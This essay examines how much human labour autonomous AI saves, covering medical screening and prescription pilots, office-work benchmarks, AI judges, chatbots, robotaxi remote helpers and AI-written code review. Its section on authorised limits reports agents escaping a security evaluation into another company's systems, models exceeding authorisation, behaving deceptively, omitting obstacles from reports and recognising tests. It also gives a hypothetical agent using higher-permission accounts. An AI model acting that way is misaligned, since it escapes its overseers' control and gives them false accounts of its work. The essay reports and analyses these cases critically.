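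Utah has approved more pilots. In one, an AI made by Nolla Health chooses among eight acne creams and gels and can start a new treatment. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that physicians will review the first 100 patients' prescriptions beforehand and the next 400 patients' afterwards, then check at least 10% a month. The reviewed groups are smaller than Doctronic's, which is reasonable if the most likely harm is dry or peeling skin.

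### What else the clinician did

An eye specialist looking for retinopathy may notice another disease. In the 2018 trial, the reading centre saw enlarged optic cups, a possible sign of glaucoma, in 11 people, and the AI gave six of them a negative result. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of the six had some form of glaucoma. The AI also gave a negative result to 13 people with possible signs of macular degeneration, another cause of blindness. The trial didn't count these results as errors because the system's only task was to detect diabetic eye disease.

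How much patients lose is uncertain. Abràmoff and colleagues say there is widespread evidence that early detection is effective for diabetic retinopathy, but not for glaucoma or macular degeneration. The numbers are also very small. Still, a patient told that her eye test was clear may reasonably think somebody checked her eyes for more than one disease.

A correct answer can also mislead if nobody considers why the doctor ordered the test. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if his chest X-ray is normal. A radiologist who reads the request form can recommend one, but an AI that is given only the image can't.

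The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) similarly argues that each renewal is a chance to adjust the dose or notice that a drug no longer works, and that without these reviews patients may stay on poor treatments for years. Doctronic's AI asks whether the drug is working, but it can't change the treatment.

The AI also works with less information than a doctor who has the patient's full record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists what the record can show, including declining kidney function, a recent pregnancy, or a hospital's decision to stop a drug that the pharmacy database still shows as active. The memorandum argues that clinicians also often renew prescriptions without checking these things, for example when working through a queue of requests while covering for a colleague. But it concedes that such records matter most for chronic diseases,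 which are what the pilot treats.

The board compares the AI with what a careful doctor does at each renewal, while the memorandum compares it with what often happens. Neither gives figures for how often doctors wrongly renew a prescription. The state has still tightened the rules. The memorandum proposes removing drugs for irregular heartbeat and asking patients on blood thinners about signs of bleeding before each renewal.

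### Who is liable?

A patient can sue a doctor who carelessly misses a disease, but it is less clear whom the patient can sue if no doctor checked the result. The eye system's manufacturer accepts liability by contract, an arrangement that *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls innovative but exceptional.

Doctronic's terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. Utah's AI office objected that the company was in effect exercising clinical judgement, and proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals. The agreement preserves an injured patient's right to seek any legal remedy, but Michelle Mello of Stanford thinks it leaves the company's accountability for prescribing errors unclear, according to TechTarget.

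A doctor's name may still appear on an AI's prescription. Utah agreed not to discipline Doctronic's clinicians merely for being named as the prescriber on a renewal that the AI handled. Nolla's prescriptions will also carry a clinician's name, although no person writes them. A patient who sees the name could easily assume that the clinician has considered her case.

Nash and colleagues found no established framework for deciding who is liable when an autonomous X-ray tool makes an error. The instructions for existing tools usually make the healthcare professional responsible for every decision, which is hard to apply when no professional has seen the X-ray. Some people would hold the manufacturer liable and others the hospital.

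Liability also affects how well these systems perform, because someone has to choose the threshold for referring a patient. A company that pays for missed diseases has a reason to make its AI strict, while one that pays nothing has a reason to maximise coverage, which is what it sells. However, a fully liable company could make its AI refer nearly everyone to avoid lawsuits, and specialists would then have to see many healthy people. A regulator could limit this by setting a minimum specificity, as the eye trial did.

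### When the alternative is no examination

Supporters of these systems argue that comparing them with a careful clinician is unrealistic, because many patients don't see one. Abràmoff and colleagues report that fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as recommended, and that this hadn't improved in 15 years. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* cites a randomised trial in which an autonomous AI raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100%.

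Suppose 1,000 people have retinopathy that needs a specialist's attention. If half of them attend an annual examination and the specialist never misses a case, 500 get a diagnosis. An AI with 87% sensitivity that tests all 1,000 at their usual clinic would find 870. But those 870 still have to visit a specialist, and if only half do, 435 will get care, fewer than the 500 without the AI. For the AI to improve on that, at least 58% of the people it refers have to go. That seems likely, since they have just learned that something is wrong, but a clinic should check.

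Without an unsupervised AI report, an X-ray usually has to wait for a radiologist. Nash and colleagues cite estimates that Britain has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs and that 330,000 X-rays have waited over 30 days for a report. If the AI signed off the normal films, radiologists could reach a patient with cancer sooner, and that benefit might outweigh the harm from a few misses. A hospital could instead use the AI to move suspicious films to the front of the queue and still have a person read them all. That would help the sickest patients without the risk of unsupervised reports, but it wouldn't reduce the radiologists' work.

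The argument is weaker for prescriptions. According to the Utah memorandum, 22% of adults in the state have no primary care provider, and new patients can wait weeks or months for an appointment. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that Dan Liljenquist of Intermountain Health, a hospital group, expects up to 40% of today's providers to have retired by 2035. But everyone who uses Doctronic's service already has a prescription, and a Utah pharmacist can give an emergency refill, often for 30 days, without the prescriber's approval, so few of these patients would have to stop their medicine immediately without the service.

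The memorandum also cites an estimate that 125,000 American deaths a year are connected to people not taking their medicine as prescribed. Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting a prescription, including its cost. At that rate, faster renewals could prevent at most about 37,500 of the deaths, and they wouldn't help people who can't afford the drug.

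Autonomous systems can also replace care that patients were already getting. A clinic that buys an eye-screening system for people who never see a specialist may start using it for everyone, including people who used to see one every year. Those people could lose the chance that a specialist would notice glaucoma, and they benefit little from easier access because they already had it. The clinic could avoid this by offering the automated test only to patients who missed their last specialist appointment.

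## Do software agents meet it in office and customer-service work?

Suppose the refund shop asks an agent for a report on last year's refunds. A manager comparing it with a clerk's report might well prefer the agent's because it is clearer. To send it to the bank unchecked, she would also need to know that the totals are right, the spreadsheet opens, and the agent didn't make up figures for a month with missing records.

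In one 2025 test of office work, the best model matched or beat an experienced professional in nearly half of the comparisons. But in a test of complete freelance projects that year, the best agent did so in one project out of 40.

### Matching a professional's document

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared AI models with people on tasks from 44 occupations. The researchers work at OpenAI, which makes some of the models. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks. Each task includes a request, usually some reference files, and the document or other file the professional produced.

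The published results cover 220 of these tasks. Each model attempted each task three times, and three experts from the relevant occupation graded each attempt by ranking it against the professional's work, with neither labelled. Each comparison took over an hour. The experts rated 47.6% of the work by Claude Opus 4.1, the best model, as good as the professional's or better. GPT-5's win rate was 39%. Two equally good professionals would each win about half the time, so the best model was close to an expert by this measure.

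Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review the GPT-5 work that had lost to a professional's. The experts most often called it acceptable but weaker, and in 23% of the ratings they thought GPT-5's version was better. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were catastrophic, a category for mistakes like insulting a customer or giving the wrong diagnosis. Since GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, up to 18% of all its work was unfit for use, including nearly 2% that was catastrophic.

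A reviewer who reads each document can discard the bad ones. Without a reviewer, about 18 catastrophic documents in every 1,000 would go out. The professionals presumably produced some bad work too, but Patwardhan and colleagues didn't estimate how much, so we can't tell whether GPT-5 produced more of it.

The tasks were also easier than the jobs they came from, because each request explained everything the model needed. When the requests were cut to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the missing context. The researchers also left out tasks that depended on talking to other people, using a company's own software or knowing things that nobody had written down, so the results don't show whether a model could do those parts of the job.

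OpenAI now has an internal successor, GDPval v2, with longer assignments in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released that November, scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra. The gain is evidence of progress, but we can't tell how either model compares with a professional without the actual scores.

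Another result for the same model is more relevant to unsupervised work. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts in AA-AnalystAgent, a test of finding and calculating figures from real spreadsheets and reports. It therefore got the other 37.5% wrong at least once. Its average score could still be high, as with agent B in "Why is a good average not enough?". If it got each of those questions right four times out of five, it would average 92.5%.

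### Finishing a freelance project

In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues gave agents whole projects from the freelance market. Most of these researchers work at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, or at Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing models. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation, data analysis and game development, which represent over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000. According to Scale AI, the median project took a person about 11.5 hours and cost $200.

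Each project has a client's brief, any files the client supplied, and the work a paid professional delivered. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

The first results were very low. United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* gives 2.5% for an agent called Manus (six of 240 projects), 2.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (five) and 1.7% for GPT-5 (four).

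The rate has since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% (38 of 240 projects) for Claude Fable 5. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, dates the new record to July 2026 and puts it slightly higher, at 16.1%. With so few projects, the 95% margin of error on Fable 5's score is nearly five percentage points either way.

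Some of the rise probably comes from a better setup for the agents. The newer models could use over 30 professional applications on a full desktop computer and take up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticised each piece of work, and the first revised it until the critic was satisfied or the budget ran out, at $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the others. The rise therefore exaggerates how much the models themselves improved, but the scores are a fair guide to what a company could get from them, since it could give its agents the same tools.

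In one project, a client wanted a 3D model of her engagement ring with a differently shaped stone. Fable 5's ring looked much better than those of earlier AI models, but on closer inspection the prongs that hold the stone were crude. The Center for AI Safety also shows an animated advertisement and a floor plan with pictures of a redesigned bathroom, both by Fable 5, and judges that a client would not accept any of the three as finished work.

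A second freelancer given the same briefs would presumably also do worse than the first on some projects, so the human score to beat is below 100%. It must still be far above 15.8%, or freelancers would have few returning clients.

### Why the two scores are so far apart

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Office tasks from 44 occupations | Freelance projects in 23 fields |
| Median time for a professional | 5 hours (220 published tasks) | About 11.5 hours |
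| Question for the graders | Which piece of work is better? | Would a client accept this as at least as good as the professional's? |
| Best score at launch in 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Newest result | 6.2-point gain on a successor test | 15.8% |

Part of the gap arises because many of the freelance projects need 3D models, video or sound, and current agents are weak at operating the programs that produce them. A law firm could still use an agent that writes good legal memos but is very bad at animation.

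Two experts grading the same GDPval comparison agreed only 71% of the time, so grading errors could also inflate a model's score. A model whose work was always slightly worse than the professional's would still score 20% if graders mistakenly preferred it in 20% of cases, and about 50% if they couldn't tell the difference. Such disagreement matters less when a deliverable is missing or visibly broken, because most people would reject it.

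A complete project, like any long task, also gives an agent more chances to spoil the result. If every project had ten independent parts and all had to be acceptable, an agent that got each part right 69% of the time would complete about 2.5% of projects, and one that got each part right 83% of the time would complete about 15.5%. Under these invented assumptions, an agent could go from the first score to roughly the newest one by becoming moderately better at every part. Further small improvements would raise the automation rate quickly, so a low score today is a poor reason to expect slow progress.

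Task length alone doesn't explain the gap. In GDPval, models did best on tasks that take a person under two hours and worse as tasks got longer. In the Remote Labor Index, their success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as tasks got longer. Agents failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, and finished in minutes some coding work that would take a person hours. So a company can't choose safe work for its agents just by keeping tasks short, even though the time horizons in "Why is a good average not enough?" might suggest that it could.

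The Remote Labor Index is the closer of the two tests to the standard for an agent that works alone, because its graders judge whether the whole job is good enough to hand over. But each job still begins with a clear brief and ends with a delivery. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) review both tests and a third, APEX-Agents. They expect higher scores to correlate with real usefulness, but think the tasks are too self-contained for even a high score to show that agents could do a whole digital job.

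A company can leave an agent with a 15.8% automation rate unsupervised only if it knows in advance which projects will succeed. Otherwise, someone has to inspect every project and send back about five out of six.

### Letting another AI accept the work

A company might try to hand that inspection to a second AI. The Center for AI Safety built such a judge to save money on grading. It inspects the agent's work and the professional's in real applications, then judges whether a client would accept the agent's version. The researchers adjusted its strictness until it accepted roughly 3% of projects by earlier models, about the same share as human evaluators had accepted.

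On newer models, the judge was far too generous.

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

For Opus 4.8, these percentages mean that people accepted 20 of the 240 projects and the judge accepted 45. Even if the judge's 45 included all 20 that people accepted, people would have rejected the other 25. A company that relied on the judge would send its clients more bad projects than good ones. For GPT-5.5, people accepted 15 and the judge accepted 43, so about two-thirds of the projects the judge accepted would be bad.

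In the bathroom project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture that it had made with an image generator instead of its 3D model. The 3D model was malformed and had no surface textures. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D file and look around, which takes the same skill with professional software that the agents lack. An AI judge therefore tends to fail on the same cases as the worker, and this problem also limits the use of a second AI as a safety check.

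The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help a company choose between two agents. But its strictness was set using older models, and it approved far too much of the newer models' work. A company that replaces its agent would need people to check the judge again.

### When the agent talks to customers

Neither test covers much of a customer-service clerk's work. She has to find out what the customer wants, sometimes from someone angry or confused, and her promises may bind the company.

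Air Canada's website chatbot told a customer whose grandmother had died that he could buy his ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy didn't allow this, and it refused to pay him. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before a small claims tribunal in British Columbia that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal held that a company is responsible for the information on its website, whether it comes from an ordinary page or a chatbot. It awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

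The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning is hard to dispute. The airline would have had the same problem if a clerk had made the promise by telephone. If customers can rely on what a clerk tells them, a company that replaces the clerk with a software agent can't reasonably expect them to check the agent's answers against company policy.

The sum was small, but a chatbot can repeat a mistake many times before anyone notices. If the airline's chatbot had misled 1,000 customers in the same way and each had won the same amount, the airline would have owed about C$650,000. Most of those customers would probably not have sued, so the airline would have paid less but also had less reason to find the error.

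Companies' own figures may not show such errors. Suppose a firm announces that its agent handles 800 of every 1,000 conversations without passing them to a person. If 60 of those customers gave up and 40 received a wrong answer, the agent resolved only 700. To compare the agent with the clerks it replaced, the firm would have to ask a sample of customers some weeks later whether their problem was solved, and have the same information about customers whom clerks had served.

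For the same reason, a company's decision to keep its agent or bring its staff back doesn't tell us much about how well the agent works. It may rehire people because the agent made too many mistakes or because the company received more calls than it expected. A company that keeps the agent may be satisfied with the service, or may never have counted the wrong answers.

### Longer work with a person nearby

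According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its own research agents had needed human intervention in over half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

The agents completed fewer than half of the tasks without help, and fewer than 40% if, for example, 80% succeeded. As with test drivers, some of the interventions may have been unnecessary.

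Agents can still do a great deal of work with little supervision. In 2026, agents supervised by one engineer ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, to the programming language Rust in 11 days. A port is unusually easy to check because the new program should do what the old one does, so an engineer can run both and compare the results. Somebody writing a business plan has no finished version to compare it with. The port also doesn't show how well the agents would have done without an engineer supervising them.

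### Staying within authorised limits

A clerk who issues refunds using her manager's password has not done her job properly, even if every customer receives the right amount. Her employer expects her to do only what she is authorised to do, ask when she is unsure, and report truthfully what she did. An agent that works alone must meet the same expectations. A test that checks only the finished work may miss a violation.

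OpenAI built a test of this after its agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and measures how often it goes beyond what it was authorised to do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time when it ran without the safeguards used in the public product. GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. By the zero-failure rule, if the test had 100 runs, for instance, the true rate could still be about 3%.

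The improvement did not last into the next version. Later in September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) writes in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests, sometimes didn't accurately disclose what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised task without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope or for telling users about its work. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI would keep the underlying model for later versions and train it further, rewarding the right behaviour.

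According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the same model had become better at finishing difficult tasks and was less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before the work is complete. Jain said the balance between persistence and staying in scope was hard to find.

The refund shop would face the same difficulty. Suppose the payment system rejects a refund because the customer's card has expired. An agent that gives up at every obstacle will pass a lot of work back to the clerks. An agent trained to persist may ask the customer for another card, which is what the shop wants, or it may find an account with wider permissions and pay the refund from there. Both would count as completed refunds, so a shop that rewards only completion would encourage both equally.

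OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. The company had paused training of its most capable models and had only recently resumed, after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). This precaution protects outsiders during training but is less useful to customers, whose agents often need the internet to work.

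The new version does not fully fix the problem. The safety overview of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes both new models as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developers intend. But they were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. If a model behaves better because it recognises a test, its results are a poorer guide to how it will behave unsupervised.

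Leaving out obstacles matters because an unsupervised agent's report is often all that anyone reads. If the agent pays 190 of 200 refunds and reports that it couldn't pay the other ten, a clerk can deal with them in the morning. If it reports only that it has processed the refunds, ten customers will wait until they complain. The shop can check reported payments against its bank records, but it has no such record to check when the agent reports that it looked carefully at every photograph of a broken lamp.

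## How much labour is saved when the machine still needs help?

Most of the systems in the previous sections still need people some of the time. A company that uses one has to decide how many extra mistakes to accept and how much human help to keep. More help prevents mistakes but reduces the labour saved.

### The break-even rule

Suppose that removing a person saves w on each task, and that an error costs L on average. If the error rate rises by d when she leaves, the extra errors cost d × L per task. The company comes out ahead only if this is less than w, so

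d < w / L

If a company saves $5 per task and an error costs $2,000, it can tolerate an increase in the error rate of 0.25 percentage points, or one more error in every 400 tasks.

| Average cost of an error | Extra errors a $5 saving can cover |
|---|---|
| $50 | 1 in 10 tasks |
| $2,000 | 1 in 400 |
| $100,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| $10 million | 1 in 2 million |

Removing a supervisor without improving the machine raises the rate of uncorrected errors by e × c, where e is the machine's error rate and c is the share of its errors that the supervisor caught. The refund agent gets 4% of requests wrong and the clerk catches three-quarters of those errors, so removing her raises that rate by 3 percentage points. If checking a request costs the shop £1, removing her saves money only if the average error costs less than about £33.

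The average cost of an error has to include rare disasters. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 errors cost $20 each and the other one costs $1 million. A manager who had seen only the $20 errors would think that saving $5 per task justifies an error rate up to 25 percentage points higher than a human's. The true average is about $1,020 per error, so the saving justifies an increase of less than half a percentage point.

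Where errors are expensive, the company also has trouble showing that its system meets the limit. By the zero-failure rule, the company would need about six million tasks without a failure to show that the system fails less than once in two million.

The break-even rule works for a shop risking its own money, but it can permit far too much harm to other people. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control*, the company's cars were driving over four million miles and providing over 400,000 rides a week in February 2026, or about ten miles per ride. At the human rate in Teoh and colleagues' study, a million rides of that length would involve about 0.22 fatal crashes. Suppose that removing the driver saves $10 a ride and a fatal crash costs the company $10 million. The rule would then allow one extra fatal crash per million rides, bringing the total to more than five times the human rate. A taxi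 firm therefore has to match human drivers on safety before it considers savings.

### Giving the machine an easier job

A company can choose an operating domain where less can go wrong. Driverless metro trains and mining trucks don't have to work out whether a child is about to step out between parked cars, because the trains run on tracks that the public can't normally enter and the trucks run on private roads where the mining company decides who else may drive.

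Somebody has to pay for the fences around the machine's work area and keep people out. The machine can't work outside the fences, so this approach doesn't suit a taxi firm, which can't fence off a city.

For the refund agent, a limit on order size serves the same purpose. Suppose a wrong decision costs £30 on average for orders under £100, and £400 for larger ones. If checking a request costs £1, skipping the check saves money as long as it adds fewer than 3.3 percentage points of errors on small orders, or 0.25 on large ones. If 80% of requests are for small orders, the shop might stop checking those and have the clerk check only the other 20%. These will probably take longer than average to check, so the shop would save less than 80% of her checking time.

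Even in a closed space, a machine may have to work about as well as a person. In 2021 Phantom Auto sold software for operating forklifts and other vehicles remotely. Its co-founder Elliot Katz said in Tech Brew's *What we get wrong about machines taking our jobs, part 2* that customers would need an autonomous forklift to work at a human level: "If a forklift gets stuck, that's not deployable." Katz had an interest in saying so, since his company sold a way for people to help stuck machines remotely. But a warehouse that must send someone to free a forklift several times a day has saved less labour than it expected.

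### Stopping, and where stopping is dangerous

A machine that can stop safely doesn't have to solve every problem itself. In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey asked seven driverless-vehicle companies how they use remote helpers, and he later published their replies. Interiano (2026) explains in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that if no helper answers a request from one of Aurora's driverless trucks, the truck should make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Motional's car also comes to a controlled stop, and if remote advice can't get it moving again, the company may send someone out. The stop prevents a crash but creates work for whoever has to fetch the car.

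Stopping a car to avoid a crash may cause one if it stops in a motorway lane. Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to creep onto the shoulder at 2 miles an hour. Waymo told the senator in its letter that nobody had yet used the tool outside training. Tesla's helpers may take direct control as a last resort, at up to 10 miles an hour, to move a car out of what Tesla's letter calls a "compromising position".

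An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and a software agent that stops halfway through moving customer accounts from one database to another may leave some accounts in both and others in neither. The agent's designers would have to make each step reversible, or let it stop only between steps.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on the seven replies, also notes that a vehicle that loses its connection has to reach a safe place without the advice it was waiting for. If it asked for help because it didn't know how to get out of a junction, it may have to stop there.

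When many cars make safe stops at once, they can also block a city's streets, as happened during the San Francisco power cut. Philip Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software didn't appear to have failed and blamed an "operational management failure". Each car may therefore have done what its designers intended.

### What a remote helper can and cannot do

Waymo's cars send requests for help to a pool of remote agents, who don't watch the cars between requests. The car's software determines whether to use an agent's answer. According to Waymo's letter, an answer takes seconds on average, and the car usually resolves the problem by itself before the answer arrives. May Mobility's helpers work in a similar way, approving or suggesting driving choices that would take the vehicle outside its pre-approved behaviour.

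Remote help makes the machine's job easier only when the problem can wait. A car going 30 miles an hour would travel about 67 metres in the five seconds a remote agent might need to study a picture. Waymo says it doesn't rely on remote agents to avoid collisions. The car has to do that alone, so it needs to avoid collisions as well as a human driver does, however many agents the company employs.

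The companies' average one-way latency, the time a signal takes to travel between car and helper, ranges from about 100 to 300 milliseconds. Waymo gives a median of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it found no research or federal standard that sets a limit for remote advice. At 30 miles an hour, a car travels about 1.3 metres in the extra tenth of a second that a signal from abroad takes. That would matter to somebody steering the car, but the delay is short compared with the seconds an agent spends looking at the scene.

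A wrong answer from a remote worker is a more serious problem than a slow one. Every company told the senator that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but one of the Waymos that passed a school bus in Austin had followed a remote worker's mistaken answer.

### How many vehicles can one helper serve?

If each vehicle asks for help r times an hour and each request takes m minutes, it needs rm minutes of help per hour. A helper who is busy for a share u of her time provides 60u minutes of help per hour. She can therefore serve

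60u / (rm)

vehicles. If a vehicle needs help once every two hours (r = 0.5), each request takes four minutes and she is busy half of the time, she can serve 15.

The company doesn't keep a helper busy all the time because requests arrive irregularly. If a single helper is busy half the time and requests come at random, half of them will arrive while she is occupied. If ten helpers share one queue and are also busy half the time, the chance that all ten are occupied is about 4%, according to a standard queueing formula. This is a good reason to pool helpers across cities, as Waymo does. Breaks also reduce the number of vehicles a helper can serve. May Mobility requires ten minutes off for every 75 worked, so these breaks alone take up about 12% of a helper's time.

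The next table compares the helpers' hours with those of one driver per vehicle, with m still at four minutes and u at one half.

| Requests per vehicle per hour | Vehicles per helper | Driver hours saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 75 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 15 | 93% |
| 2 | 3.75 | 73% |
| 6 | 1.25 | 20% |

Most of the labour saving comes from the first reductions in requests for help. Cutting requests from two an hour to one every two hours saves another 20% of the driver hours, while cutting them further to one every ten hours saves only about 5% more.

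One helper for 15 vehicles can be too few when something affects every vehicle at once. If a power cut raises r from 0.5 to 6, the 15 vehicles need 15 × 6 × 4 = 360 minutes of help per hour. That would take six helpers working without pause, or 12 if each is busy only half the time. A company that kept six helpers on duty for every 15 vehicles, in case this happened, would save 60% of the driver hours instead of 93%.

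The alternative is to run fewer vehicles when helpers are scarce. Zoox says in its letter that it tracks how busy its helpers are in real time and, if necessary, transfers requests to another centre, brings in more helpers or offers fewer robotaxis. Taking cars off the road protects other road users, but passengers lose the service, perhaps when buses and trains have also stopped. It works only if the cars can get out of the way without help.

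### What robotaxi companies disclose

Waymo has about 70 remote agents on duty at any given time, or one for every 43 cars. Staffing those 70 posts around the clock takes about 300 people working 40 hours a week.

Some of the cars are always parked or charging, so it is more useful to compare the agents' hours with hours of driving. Waymo doesn't publish its driving hours, but if its cars average 15 miles an hour, four million miles a week take about 267,000 hours. The agents work 70 × 168 = 11,760 hours a week, or one hour for about every 23 hours of driving. Remote assistance would therefore take a little over 4% of the hours that human drivers would have spent at the wheel. At twice that speed, the share would still be under 9%.

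These figures don't show how much the cars depend on the agents. If the agents never paused, they could give about 2.6 minutes of help per hour of driving. That would be enough if the cars rarely got stuck, with one four-minute problem every hour and a half, or if they often needed guidance, with a ten-second question about every four minutes.

Telling these apart requires knowing how often the cars request help, which all seven companies refused to tell the senator. Several called this confidential business information. May Mobility added that companies measure it differently, so a comparison could mislead. Waymo argues that a raw count of requests says little about performance, because its cars resolve most of their requests themselves. It also says that requests per mile have fallen materially, but gives no figures.

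Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, thinks the companies have a different motive for withholding the numbers. In Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely*, she argues that the figures would show how far away truly autonomous vehicles are. That is plausible, but a company whose cars rarely need help might also keep its rate secret from competitors. Waymo's objection to a raw count is reasonable too, but Markey had also asked how often human input changed what the vehicle planned to do, and that figure would leave out requests for help that the car resolved by itself.

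Motional reported that the share of its remote interactions concerning unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% in 2022 to about 6% by 2026. This shows that its cars improved at getting past obstacles relative to their other problems, but not that they ask for help less often, since the share would also fall if other kinds of request increased.

A company can also move the driver from the robotaxi to a car that follows it. Elon Musk said in January 2026 that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin were driving with no safety monitor inside. According to Futurism, the news site Electrek reported that Tesla appeared to have people following the robotaxis in another car for the whole trip. If so, each of those rides still needed a driver and a second car. Tech Brew reported in 2021 that technicians often followed Waymo's early driverless vans in Arizona too. This practice is sensible as a temporary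 stage of testing, but the company saves no labour while it lasts.

### When code arrives faster than people can review it

An organisation can also let a machine work alone on everything except the step that is hard to undo. *Navigating the AI Autonomy Continuum*, the US defence department's guidance for software teams, gives the example of an agent that can open a pull request (a proposed change to a program) but can't merge it into the program. In the refund shop, the agent might approve refunds all day and a clerk might release the money in the evening.

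This protects the shop only if the clerk checks the refunds she releases. If she checks every one properly, the shop again has a person in the loop. According to the defence guidance, human review can become a bottleneck in high-volume work, and constant review can cost more than it saves.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company where this happened. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told several hundred engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The company did not limit spending on the tools. The study covers 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

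| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Total pull requests (early 2025 = 100) | 100 | 310 |
| People acting as reviewers (early 2025 = 100) | 100 | 150 |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

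By the end, AI had written about 90% of the pull requests, going by the company's own labels. Output per developer doubled, but AI may not account for all of the increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, adjusting for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate was a 46% increase. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

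The number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. In early 2025, people reviewed about 89 of every 100 pull requests. By April 2026 there were 310 pull requests for every 100 before, and people reviewed about 211 of them. People were therefore reviewing more than twice as many pull requests, though a smaller share of the total. The number that no person reviewed rose ninefold, from about 11 to 99.

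Reviewers coped mostly by approving more pull requests without comment. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while silent approvals roughly doubled. A silent approval may follow a careful reading, so the increase doesn't prove that reviewers stopped paying attention, but it is what you would expect if they had run out of time.

The code didn't obviously get worse. Developers sometimes undo a merged change because it caused a problem, and the share of pull requests that undid one fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. The missing human reviews may rarely have caught serious errors, or the AI reviewers may have caught them instead. Some damage may also take longer to appear. He et al. warn that their measures miss many defects, and they conclude only that there was no sudden drop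 in quality.

The company was unusually well placed to benefit from AI because it had generous budgets and many new code repositories. In its older repositories, the gain was small and not statistically significant. Businesses that mostly maintain old programs can therefore expect smaller gains.

### Was the labour removed, moved or changed?

At the software company, AI wrote much of the code and left people with more to review. The study measured output, so it doesn't show whether the company needed fewer engineers. It could perhaps have produced the same amount of software as before with fewer of them, but it wanted twice as much, and the number of people reviewing code grew by half.

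Robotaxis remove more labour, because nobody sits in the car. About half of Waymo's remote agents are in the Philippines, and Waymo is the only one of the seven companies to use agents overseas. Its American agents handle the most complex events, such as collisions and calls from the police. Using overseas agents reduces Waymo's wage bill by more than it reduces the hours of work, so a company's costs can be a poor measure of how much labour its machines have saved.

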